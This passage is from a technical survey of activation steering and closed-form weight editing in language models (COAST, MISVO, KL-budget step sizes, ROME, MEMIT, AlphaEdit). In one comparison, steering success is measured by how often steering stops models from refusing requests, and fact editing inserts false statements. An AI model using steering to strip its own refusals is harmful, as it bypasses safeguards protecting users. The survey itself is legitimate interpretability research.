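The earlier closed formula doesn't apply under the length constraint, so COAST starts by rotating h towards d until the cosine is c, then improves x by gradient descent among the activations that satisfy both constraints. If Σ is the identity, the initial rotation is already optimal. Nguyen and colleagues call this rotation Slerp, after a standard method in computer graphics.

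To see what Σ adds, let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 1, 0) and c = 0.5. Slerp gives (0.5, 0.866, 0). Suppose the first and third coordinates tend to be positive together, so that Σ has ones on the diagonal, 0.5 in the two entries linking those coordinates, and zeros elsewhere. COAST then gives about (0.5, 0.840, −0.210), which reduces the disturbance from 0.268 to 0.215. Lowering the third coordinate helps offset the effect of raising the first on features that combine the two.

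Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured steering success by how often steering stopped a model from refusing requests, and side effects by accuracy on six 100-question benchmarks. At the same steering success, models steered with COAST were up to 20 percent more accurate than those steered with ActAdd. COAST also succeeded up to 30 percent more often than Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane. COAST slowed generation by 0.9 to 4.0 percent.

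The comparison with slerp isolates the effect of Σ, because slerp has the same constraints but weights all directions equally. These results are percentages, averaged over all steering strengths.

| Model | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95 | 65.70 | 51.67 | 52.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10 | 60.43 | 52.68 | 54.76 |
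| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41 | 71.39 | 7.64 | 6.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88 | 72.17 | 19.28 | 19.48 |

The differences in accuracy are at most 0.33 points and go in both directions. Apart from a two-point difference in steering success on the smallest model, Σ had almost no effect. The large gains over ActAdd and Angular Steering must come mostly from features COAST shares with Slerp, which also keeps the activation's length and reaches the chosen cosine exactly.

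Nguyen and colleagues attribute Slerp's occasional wins to gradient descent step sizes that were too large, and argue that COAST should in theory do at least as well. But the theory only guarantees a lower value of δᵀΣδ. To show that this value matters, they report that its correlation with accuracy is below −0.9 on Qwen2.5-14B. Each point in that analysis is ActAdd or COAST at a different strength. Stronger steering both increases δᵀΣδ and lowers accuracy, so nearly any measure of edit size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

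Σ may work less well than G because it describes where activations lie, not how the output responds when they move, which is what G measures. Activations may vary a great deal in a direction that has little effect on later layers, or vary little in one that has a large effect. No experiment here compares the two matrices on the same task, so this argument rests only on their definitions.

### Costs for a whole response

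*Minimally Invasive Steering* extends the Fisher cost to a whole response. Entesari and colleagues add a separate vector u_t to the final activation at each position t, and optimise all these vectors afresh for every prompt. The target is a reward R, a score for the finished response, which can come from a program that returns only a number. Their method, MISVO, maximises

expected R − (λ/2) Σₜ u_tᵀF_t u_t

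where F_t is the Fisher matrix at position t and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Edits to the final activation need no Jacobian of the layers.

This version replaces the fixed concept change ρ with a penalty. If the reward rose linearly with slope g at some position, the best edit there would be F_t⁻¹g / λ, which still has the direction of the constrained minimum, with λ determining its length. In practice the reward isn't linear. MISVO samples several responses, estimates from their scores how to change each vector, subtracts λF_t u_t, and repeats, without ever inverting F_t.

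The exact KL divergence of a whole response would be hard to differentiate, because changing one token changes which text comes next. Entesari and colleagues make two approximations:

- They replace the KL divergence at each token with its quadratic Fisher approximation.
- They average the Fisher matrices over responses from the unedited model, although the edited model will write different ones.

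Because of the second approximation, they can estimate F_t once, from the first batch of responses, and reuse it. The error bound on their first-order guarantee for the gradient has a term containing the square root of the vocabulary size, which is about 316 for 100,000 tokens. The bound is therefore probably far too loose to show how small the edits have to be.

The experiments covered four models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to answer 500 prompts from a collection of human preferences, with responses scored by a small reward model. The other was to solve 120 programming problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed. Each method could generate the same number of responses, 256 or 1,024 per prompt, and was scored on its best one. The baselines were Best-of-N, which samples from the unedited model, and AISP, which searches for edits at the same place in the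 network by trying random ones.

Entesari and colleagues report that MISVO earned the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, including a tie with Best-of-N on programming with Llama-3-8B, where both passed 73.3 percent of the tests. The exception was preferences with the same model, where AISP scored 11.07 and MISVO 10.80. MISVO's clearest gain on programming was on the smallest model, where it passed 73.9 percent of the tests and Best-of-N passed 70.3 percent.

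Reward alone doesn't show whether the Fisher cost limits side effects, so the experiments also measured the KL divergence from the unedited model. This test used 100 preference prompts on the 1.2-billion-parameter model and summed the divergence over all tokens of responses that the unedited model had written.

| Method | Reward | Combined length of the edits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
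| Same method, no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Same method, penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Same method, direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – | – |

Adding the Fisher penalty cut the KL divergence by more than two-thirds without lowering the reward. This is good evidence for using a penalty, but much weaker evidence for using the Fisher matrix in particular. The penalty on plain length kept the edits so small that they hardly changed the model, and the reward fell below that of Best-of-N. A weaker length penalty might have raised the reward, but the results don't show how much KL divergence it would have added. Isolating the effect of the Fisher matrix would require varying the strength of both penalties and comparing their KL divergences at equal reward, much as Wang and colleagues did for verb endings.

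The second approximation seems harmless. In a separate run with one random seed, averaging the Fisher matrices over the unedited model's responses gave a reward of 9.26. Using the edited model's responses gave 9.06, and also updating the token probabilities gave 8.92. However, the method needs more time and memory than Best-of-N. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, it took 49 seconds per prompt and 10.7 gigabytes, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 gigabytes. On the preference task, the same reward model guided the edits and scored them, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its flaws.

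### Rare outputs cost almost nothing

An edit that exactly minimizes the KL divergence can still cause a change that matters a great deal, because the divergence weights tokens by how likely they are. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and begins a response the model should never give. Raising its logit by 5 makes it 148 times as likely. The KL divergence from that change is 0.00014, less than a two-hundredth of the divergence from moving the log-odds of A over B by 0.6. The quadratic formula gives an even lower value, 0.0000125, so using G to choose an edit does almost nothing to prevent such a change.

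If we know which output to protect, we can include it in the penalty we minimize. Let g be the gradient of its log-probability. Replacing G with G + wggᵀ, for some large weight w, heavily penalizes any edit that changes this output, and the formula for the edit with the smallest penalty stays the same. We could also require gᵀδ = 0 as a second constraint. Nguyen and colleagues' framework similarly allows a larger weight for chosen features, although their experiments use the plain average over activations. Such terms protect only the outputs we chose to include, and only on the prompts where we computed the gradients.

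## Setting the size of an activation edit

After choosing a direction v, we have to choose its multiplier α. Most people run the model at several values of α, score how strongly the target behaviour appears and how coherent the text is, and keep the best value. We can also decide in advance how far the output may move and calculate α from the derivatives.

### Sweeping the multiplier

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tuned vectors for 36 writing styles on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each style, they tried α = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at layers 16 and 20, on five questions per setting. GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses from 0 to 100 for style and for coherence. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, a stricter threshold than the 50 generally used in earlier work, they kept the one with the strongest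 style. They then searched up to 0.5 above and below that setting's α in steps of 0.1.

Five questions per setting is a very small sample, so the best of about 20 noisy averages will usually look better than it is. When Subbiah and colleagues used the vectors outside the tuning set, to steer emails and summaries, many styles came out weaker, especially second-person narration and text organised under headers, while "tweet style" became stronger. They conclude that performance depends heavily on the task and the judge used for tuning.

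A range of edit sizes that suits one model can be useless for another. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two larger models away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Using vectors of length 1, they tried multipliers (α) from 500 to 5,000 in both directions on Gemma 2 27B, but only 50 to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are shorter at the edited layer. They tuned on half the questions and tested on the other half, although 12 to 15 percent of the test questions also appeared in the tuning set of another random split.

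One study chose the steering strength α without requiring the model's output to stay coherent. It used the α whose effect on sycophancy differed most, in the intended direction, from the average effect of ten random vectors of the same length. For a "Pacifist" vector on Qwen, this rule gave α = 500, at which the model kept repeating "the truth that is the truth". The random vectors were still a useful control. At α = 200, they lowered Qwen's log-odds of a sycophantic answer by 0.76 on average, so some of the effect of the chosen vectors may come from the size of the edit and not its direction.

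The same α also has to work for every input. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied this in a simplified model where each context has its own freely trained embedding and each concept is a separate set of tokens. As α grows, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall. The peak comes at a different α in each context, and at a lower α for tokens outside the target concept than for tokens in it. Tests on eleven language models showed the same rise and fall.

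The three-token model shows this too. Adding t × (1, 0.5) to the activation raises A's logit by 1.5t and C's by 2t. The probability of A rises from 0.333 to 0.363 at t = 0.55, but by t = 3 it has dropped to 0.182 because most of the probability has moved to C. Someone who tested only t = 3 would conclude that this direction suppresses A.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy loss on a million tokens of web text. The loss grew with the square of α near zero, then levelled off. A very large edit dominates the residual stream, and after the final normalisation the model makes the same prediction for every prompt. They suggest first finding the α at which the output breaks down, then searching smaller values for the one that gives the strongest expression of the concept while keeping the loss within a set limit.

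A binary search can replace a grid sweep for choosing α. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches between 0 and 10, measuring average coherence at the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the target coherence. Ten rounds narrow the interval to less than 0.01. This works only if coherence falls steadily as α grows.

### Calculating a step from a KL budget

Suppose we allow the next-token distribution to move by a KL divergence of at most ε. The quadratic approximation predicts a divergence of ½α²vᵀGv for the edit αv. Setting this equal to ε gives

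α = √(2ε / vᵀGv)

Since vᵀGv is the variance of the entries of Jv, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities, we can compute it from one Jacobian-vector product. The original length of v doesn't affect the size of the edit, because doubling v halves α.

The table shows the results for the plain gradient direction and the corrected direction from the previous section, with ε = 0.02 in the three-token model.

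| Direction, scaled to length 1 | vᵀGv | α | Edit | Change in log-odds of A over B | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, along (1, 1) | 0.444 | 0.30 | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.0190 |
| Corrected, along (1, 3) | 0.267 | 0.39 | (0.12, 0.37) | 0.49 | 0.0199 |

For the same budget, the corrected direction allows a longer edit and moves the log-odds 15 percent further. *TeamTR* (2026), a method for fine-tuning several language models to work together, derives the general result for weight updates. Applied to activations, this result gives a maximum gain of √(2ε qᵀG⁻¹q), which the edit along G⁻¹q achieves. Maximising the concept change for a fixed disturbance therefore gives the same direction as minimising the disturbance for a fixed concept change.

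The formula is least reliable when it gives a very long edit. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that G can be degenerate, meaning that vᵀGv is zero for some directions v. In those directions, the formula sets no limit on α. A very small vᵀGv is also risky. Inside one of Janiak and colleagues' stable regions, for example, the formula may give an edit long enough to cross the boundary.

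### Adding curvature to the budget

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, replace this estimate with an upper bound on the KL divergence. They want to shorten the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They collected 50 problems, each with a verbose solution by the model and a concise one by GPT-4o. Their steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the ends of the two solutions, and they add it at every token the model generates.

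The derivation takes v to have length 1 and uses two constants. The first, s = ‖Jv‖, is the length of the logits' first derivative along v. The second, L, limits how fast the Jacobian changes along the path of the edit:

‖J(h + tv) − J(h)‖ ≤ Lt for all t between 0 and α

The logits' second derivative along v is then never longer than L, so Taylor's theorem limits the remainder to ½Lα². The whole change in the logits satisfies

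‖Δz‖ ≤ sα + ½Lα²

The next step uses the softmax Fisher matrix H, whose largest eigenvalue never exceeds ½, whatever the probabilities. It follows that KL ≤ ¼‖Δz‖² for edits of any size, and therefore

KL ≤ ¼s²α² + ¼sLα³ + (1/16)L²α⁴

To find the largest α within the budget, Azizi and colleagues drop the last term and write x = Lα/s, which turns the condition KL ≤ ε into a cubic equation:

x³ + x² = 4εL²/s⁴

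The equation's one positive solution gives a provisional strength of (s/L)x. This is slightly too large because the derivation drops a positive term, so the method multiplies it by 1 − x/4, or sets it to zero if x is above 4. If there is no curvature, the strength is 2√ε/s.

There is a simpler way to solve the same problem. The full bound is a perfect square, so it stays within the budget exactly when sα + ½Lα² ≤ 2√ε. The largest allowed strength is

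α = [√(s² + 4L√ε) − s] / L

With s = 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.001, this gives a strength of 0.0614, and the published formula gives 0.0604. With L = 50, the strengths are 0.034 and 0.020, respectively. Above about L = 141, the published formula allows no steering, although the bound it is based on still allows a strength of 0.024.

Even the exact solution is conservative because it is based on the softmax's maximum possible sensitivity. In the three-token model, s = 2 along the plain direction and the logits have no curvature, so a budget of 0.02 gives α = 0.14 instead of 0.30. The true KL divergence is then 0.0043, about a fifth of the budget. The gap could be much wider in a real model because s weights every logit equally, including those of tokens with almost no probability.

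The bound is guaranteed only if s and L are correct for the activation we edit. Azizi and colleagues estimate both from 50 activations, which takes a few seconds but makes the bound an estimate too. For s they use the median of the measured values, which about half the activations exceed, and for L they use the 95th percentile. Where s is twice the median and curvature is small, the bound rises to four times the intended budget. They also measure curvature only at the starting activations, while the proof requires a limit on it along the whole path.

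### Results on shorter reasoning

With ε = 0.001, the method chose strengths of 0.275 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.46 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both of which DeepSeek trained for reasoning, and 0.50 for QwQ-32B. The calibration examples came from MATH-500 and GSM8K, two collections of mathematics problems.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy, unsteered (%) | Accuracy, steered (%) | Tokens, unsteered | Tokens, steered | Reduction |
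|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | MATH-500 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 3,984 | 1,543 | 61% |
| Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 88.6 | 88.6 | 1,080 | 536 | 50% |
| Llama 8B | MATH-500 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 3,554 | 2,353 | 34% |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.3 | 2,610 | 850 | 67% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 4,508 | 2,222 | 51% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5 | 96.4 | 1,530 | 830 | 46% |

The steering vector made responses much shorter with almost no change in accuracy, but the budget doesn't predict how much shorter they will be. With the same ε and strength, Llama's reasoning shrank by a third on one set of problems and by two-thirds on the other.

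Azizi and colleagues also swept the strength from 0 to 0.5 for Qwen on MATH-500. The strength from the formula was close to the point where accuracy began to fall, which they take as support for their method. But this match depends on the choice of ε. If curvature is small, quadrupling ε would double the strength to about 0.55, which is beyond the end of the sweep, and accuracy had already dropped significantly by then.

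The paper reports no KL divergence measured after steering, so it isn't clear that the steered models stayed within the budget. For ε = 0.001, the bound limits the norm of the vector of all logit changes to 0.063, so the odds between any two tokens could change by at most 9 percent. That seems very little for an edit that removes half of a model's reasoning. This may be because the derivation covers an edit at a single token position, while the method edits every generated token. Later tokens attend to the edited ones, so the combined effect may be much larger than the bound for one edit.

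### Limits on length, angle, divergence and remainder

We can limit the edit's length, ‖αv‖, exactly and without computing derivatives. But this limit doesn't guarantee anything about the output, because the network is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

Angle limits also apply to the edit itself. If we keep an activation's length r fixed and turn it through an angle θ, it moves 2r sin(θ/2), which is 6.9 for r = 20 and θ = 20 degrees. Nguyen and colleagues fix the final cosine with the steering direction instead of the rotation angle, so an activation that already points partly that way moves less. Preserving length doesn't guarantee a good trade-off between steering success and benchmark performance. On Gemma-2-9B, they found that plain addition with ActAdd lowered benchmark performance by 10 to 20 percent at a steering success rate of 30 to 40 percent. Angular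 Steering, which preserves length, maintained performance but succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

A limit on the predicted KL divergence accounts for the network's sensitivity, but the prediction can be too high or too low. For the step (3, 3) in the three-token model, it was 2.5 times too high.

We can also limit the remainder, to make sure that the linear prediction itself is accurate. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) does this for edits at several places in a network at once. Let β be the list of edit strengths and W a matrix of weights on them. If L bounds the second derivatives, measured relative to W, for every edit whose "energy" βᵀWβ is below some limit, then

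error of the linear prediction ≤ (L/2) × βᵀWβ

The error therefore stays below R if the energy is below 2R/L and within the range where L is valid. The theorem applies to edits at a fixed set of places, and editing different places requires a new L. For edits at successive layers, Skifstad and colleagues multiply each layer's remainder by how strongly the following layers amplify it.

An edit can have a large effect even when the remainder is small. In the three-token model, the logits are exactly linear, so a limit on their remainder would allow an edit of any size, including one that practically eliminates B. The softmax therefore needs a separate limit. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026), a study of training steps, shows that the Taylor series for the softmax's loss converges only up to a certain step size, and gives a cautious value for that size, π divided by the difference between the largest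 and smallest entries of Jv. Along the plain direction this is 2.2. The step (3, 3) has a length of 4.2, and at that distance adding more terms to the Taylor expansion makes the prediction worse.

| Limit on | What we need to know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the edit | v and the activation's length | The size of the edit, but nothing about the output |
| Angle | The activation and the steering direction | The size of the turn, but nothing about the output |
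| Predicted KL | Jv and the token probabilities | Nothing by itself; an upper bound on the KL if s and L are valid along the whole path |
| Remainder | L | The accuracy of the linear prediction if L is valid throughout the allowed range |

The guarantees in the last two rows become estimates when we take L from a sample of activations, whether we use the sample's average, 95th percentile or largest value.

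### Backtracking and trust regions

If a prediction might be wrong, we can check it by applying the edit, running the layers above it and computing the true KL divergence. If the divergence is over the budget, we reduce α and try again, which is called backtracking. Suppose the formula gives α = 2 for a budget of 0.02, but the measured divergence is 0.08. We halve α to 1, measure 0.015 and accept the edit. Each attempt takes one partial forward pass.

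In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a version of this rule that skips the prediction. From a fixed set of strengths, they choose the largest whose measured KL divergence at the next token is within the budget. They steer models acting as agents in four simulated environments, including a web shop and a science laboratory. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 30.6 to 36.3, whereas a fixed CAA vector lowered it to 22.8. They also build a new steering vector for each task from similar past tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the KL rule.

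Backtracking on the KL divergence catches edits that disturb the output too much, but not those that fail to move the target. We can catch those with a test from classical trust-region methods, which optimise a function by repeatedly stepping within a region where a local model is assumed to be accurate. *Recursive Entropic Variational Inference for Nonlinear State-Space Models* (2025) describes the test as comparing the actual improvement with the predicted one before accepting a step. If we predict a rise of 0.42 in the log-odds and measure 0.04, the linear approximation was inaccurate for that step, so we shrink it. If the two numbers are close, we can try a larger step next time. That paper's own algorithm keeps a fixed KL limit and omits the test. It improved steadily in experiments with small limits, but steady improvement isn't guaranteed without the test.

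Both checks apply to one prediction on one prompt. The next token has a different activation and J, so the edit may affect it differently.

### Budgets for a whole response

Entesari and colleagues show that per-token KL divergences add up over a response. If the divergence at each token is at most ε, whatever text comes before it, then the divergence over a response of T tokens is at most Tε. With ε = 0.001 and 2,000 tokens, the total can reach 2. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any outcome to the square root of half the KL divergence. For a total of 2, that limit is 1, which is no restriction because a probability can't change by more than 1.

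Tiny changes at each token can add up to a large change in behaviour. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of ending its reasoning at each token, and so writes 1,000 tokens on average. Raising the chance to 0.2 percent halves the average to 500. The KL divergence at each token is only 0.0003, less than a third of the budget that Azizi and colleagues set. The accumulation is useful here, but an unwanted change can build up in the same way.

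A strength calibrated on the original model's text may also exceed the budget on text that the steered model writes. Measuring the KL divergence at every token avoids this, but only if the baseline is the original model with no edits at any earlier position. If we remove only the newest edit, the measurement leaves out the effect of all the earlier ones. Short tests can miss drift as well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the cross-entropy of steered responses at different strengths, but uses only the first 50 tokens so that responses of different lengths are comparable.

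Another option is to set one budget for the whole response and divide it up. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over a series of steps. The method chooses a strength α_t for each step t, subject to

½ Σₜ c_t α_t² ≤ B

where c_t measures how strongly an edit at that step disturbs the output and B is the total budget. Suppose there are two steps with c = 1 and c = 9, and an edit of a given size helps the target equally at both. With B = 0.05, equal strengths of 0.1 give a total gain of 0.2. Making each strength inversely proportional to c gives 0.3 and 0.033, and a total gain of 0.33. This is harder to plan for a model that writes one token at a time, because when we choose the first strength we know neither the later values of c nor how long the response will be.

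## Editing a weight matrix in closed form

Adding Δ to a weight matrix W changes the matrix's output for an input k by exactly Δk, however large Δ is. The approximation is in assuming that the rest of the network will respond to the new output as intended.

### A layer that maps keys to values

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes one fact at a time. It edits the second of the two matrices in an MLP. The first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the activation into a vector k, the "key". The second matrix, W, turns k into a "value", Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The layer works roughly like a lookup table. The key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that later layers turn into the answer "Seattle". To get "Paris" instead, we change the value for that key.

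To find where to edit, the researchers added noise to the tokens of a subject's name and then restored the original activations one at a time. On average over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave to the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. ROME therefore edits a middle-layer MLP and computes the key at the last token of the name, averaging over 50 short random texts that end with the name.

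ROME finds the new value, v, by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP's output with a trial value, runs the real layers above it, and adjusts the value until the model predicts the new answer. A KL penalty on the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" helps preserve the model's other associations with the subject. ROME runs the upper layers rather than linearising them, but it assumes they will respond to v in other prompts as they did in the sampled ones.

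### The edit that disturbs stored keys least

The output for k has to change by r = v − Wk. For one coordinate of the output, let δ be the change to the corresponding row of W. Then kᵀδ must equal that coordinate of r. The same edit changes the output for a stored key kᵢ by kᵢᵀδ, and the mean square of these changes is δᵀCδ, where C is the average of kᵢkᵢᵀ. People call C the covariance of the keys, although they don't subtract the mean. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text.

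Minimising δᵀCδ subject to kᵀδ = r is the problem we already solved for activations, with C as the cost matrix, k as the gradient and r as the concept change. The solution is δ = rC⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Each output coordinate has its own r but the same k and C, so stacking the rows gives

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where r is now a column vector.

Suppose, for example, that each key has two entries and there is a single output, with C = diag(9, 1), k = (1, 1) and r = 1. Then C⁻¹k = (1/9, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 10/9, so the edit is (0.1, 0.9). The plain edit, which treats all keys alike, is (0.5, 0.5).

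| Input | Change from the plain edit | Change from the corrected edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), a common direction | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1), a rare direction | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (1, 0.5), the same subject in another sentence | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Mean squared change over stored keys | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The correction reduces the edit's effect on the common input but increases its effect on the rare one. It also makes the edit depend mostly on the rare coordinate, so the new fact is recalled more weakly if another sentence gives the subject a slightly different key. Averaging the key over many prefixes reduces this risk.

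C resembles the matrix Σ that COAST uses for activations, since both describe where vectors usually lie. C has a firmer justification, because δᵀCδ is exactly the mean squared change in the layer's output over the sampled keys. But this measure treats all output directions equally, even though later layers are much more sensitive to some than to others. Accounting for these differences requires derivatives of the whole network's loss.

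### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They counted an edit as successful if the edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. They measured generalisation by making the same comparison on reworded prompts, and specificity by checking that the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

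On 7,500 of these statements, ROME changed GPT-2 XL's answer to 100 percent of the original prompts and 96.4 percent of the reworded ones. Specificity fell only from 78.1 to 75.4 percent. Fine-tuning one layer also changed every answer, but specificity dropped to 40.4 percent. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from a more restrained form of fine-tuning. They picked ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as the other text, but found it somewhat less fluent.

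ROME edits a fact in only one direction. After we change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", it may still complete "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" as before, and changing both completions takes two edits.

### Many facts at once

An exact constraint suits a single fact. For thousands, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced it with a penalty. Their method, MEMIT, minimises

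Σ ‖Δkᵢ‖² over stored keys + Σ ‖Δkⱼ − rⱼ‖² over new facts

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the changes we want in the matrix's output for each key. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant λ, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the edit protects stored keys.

With one new fact and C₀ = diag(9, 1), the example above gives (0.053, 0.474). This is ROME's edit multiplied by 0.53, so the output for the new key changes by only about half the requested amount. Making C₀ ten times smaller raises this fraction to 0.92. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with memorisation as a constraint in ROME and a least-squares term in MEMIT.

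MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It uses gradient descent to find the activation that layer 8 should produce for each new fact. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed to reach that activation, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on. Editing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, so MEMIT recomputes the activations after each layer.

MEMIT inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements together into GPT-J and scored 98.9 percent for success, 88.6 percent for generalisation and 73.7 percent for specificity. Specificity before editing was 83.5 percent. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, the three scores were 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8 percent. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J gave about 50 percent on all three, no better than choosing between the two answers at random. ROME worked well for up to 10 edits, but its results were getting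 worse by 32.

### Projecting edits away from stored keys

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this tradeoff by allowing changes only in directions that stored keys don't use. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. A projection matrix P keeps only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero. Then PK₀ = 0, so an edit ΔP doesn't change the layer's output for any of the collected keys.

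The projection already protects the stored keys, so the objective no longer needs a term for them. The remaining terms are the error on the new facts, a penalty on the size of the edit, and a penalty on changes to keys from earlier edits. The solution again has a closed form, and P is computed once and reused for all later edits.

In practice eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01. In the two-number example, we would need a cut-off above 1 to keep any direction. If we keep only the second coordinate and still require the full change, the edit is (0, 1). This edit leaves the output for the common input (1, 0) unchanged, but it changes the output for the rare input (0, 1) by the full amount, and the mean squared change rises from 0.9 to 1.

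The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that estimating the protected directions from a finite sample makes the projection approximate, so part of each edit still affects stored knowledge. It credits an earlier method, BetaEdit, with measuring this effect and how it accumulates over successive edits.

### What happens after thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence on Llama 3 8B. The table gives percentages.

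| Method | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did far better than the older methods, but it still lost more than 20 points of specificity, so the projection doesn't protect all related facts. The damage also depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT still had a success rate of 98.6 percent after the same number of edits, though specificity fell from 83.1 to 63.6 percent.

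The two-number example shows one way successive edits interfere. After the edit (0.1, 0.9), suppose a second edit must restore the original output for the key (0, 1). That output is now 0.9 too high, so ROME adds (0, −0.9). The total edit becomes (0.1, 0), and the first fact loses 90 percent of its change. Solving for both facts together gives (1, 0), which satisfies both requests but changes the output for the common input (1, 0) by 1. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, which leaves much more room for compatible edits, but only if the method accounts for earlier ones.

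*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found this kind of interference in GPT-J. Specificity fell continuously as MEMIT inserted 2,000 facts one at a time. ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, and its individual edits were more likely to disable the whole model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, extended the test to 10,000 edits, made one at a time on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They also derived upper limits on how fast the edited weights can grow:

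- If the method ignores earlier edits, the limit on the norm of W rises in proportion to the number of edits.
- If it adds the keys of earlier edits to the ones it protects, as AlphaEdit does, the limit rises with the logarithm of that number.
- If each step reproduces the result of solving for all edits at once, the limit stays constant.

For the last option they derived an update rule. In simplified notation,

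W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where A is a running sum of kkᵀ over stored keys and all edited keys, including the new one. This is the classical recursive least-squares update. It doesn't require storing every earlier edit, but the keys and target values must come from the original model, so we have to keep a copy of its weights. The equivalence is exact if we edit one layer or treat the layers independently. With MEMIT's usual procedure, in which edits to one layer change the keys of the next, the result can deviate from the joint solution.

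The measured results followed the same order. Methods that did not account for earlier edits typically deteriorated within a few hundred steps, while those that protected earlier keys lasted for thousands. For the version of MEMIT that protects earlier keys, the weight norm shot up at around 6,000 edits, just as editing success and accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply. Several other methods shrink or filter each edit afterwards, but this delayed the deterioration by only a few hundred edits when the underlying method did not account for earlier ones.

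The recursive version of MEMIT degraded much less on Qwen3-8B. As the number of CounterFact edits rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the success rate fell from 98.8 to 91.3 percent, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5 to 70.5 percent. The norm of the first edited layer still grew from 170 to 212, although the growth slowed.

A growing norm could be a symptom of collapse rather than its cause. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) provides better evidence because it intervenes on vector length. Before each edit, its method rescales the new value vector to a reference length from the original model without changing the vector's direction. Over 19,086 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, and 20,877 from CounterFact, this was the only method tested that didn't clearly deteriorate. Controlling length therefore seems to prevent much of the damage, at least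 for edits like these.

Edits can succeed at a high rate and still damage other facts. *KLOD* (2026) applied up to 150,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, using extra terms in the objective to preserve the model's predictions for outputs other than the target. About 90 percent of the edits still worked at the end, but the score for unrelated questions had dropped from over 85 to around 60. The competing methods LocFT-BF and UltraEdit ended with scores of roughly 30 and 10 on those questions.

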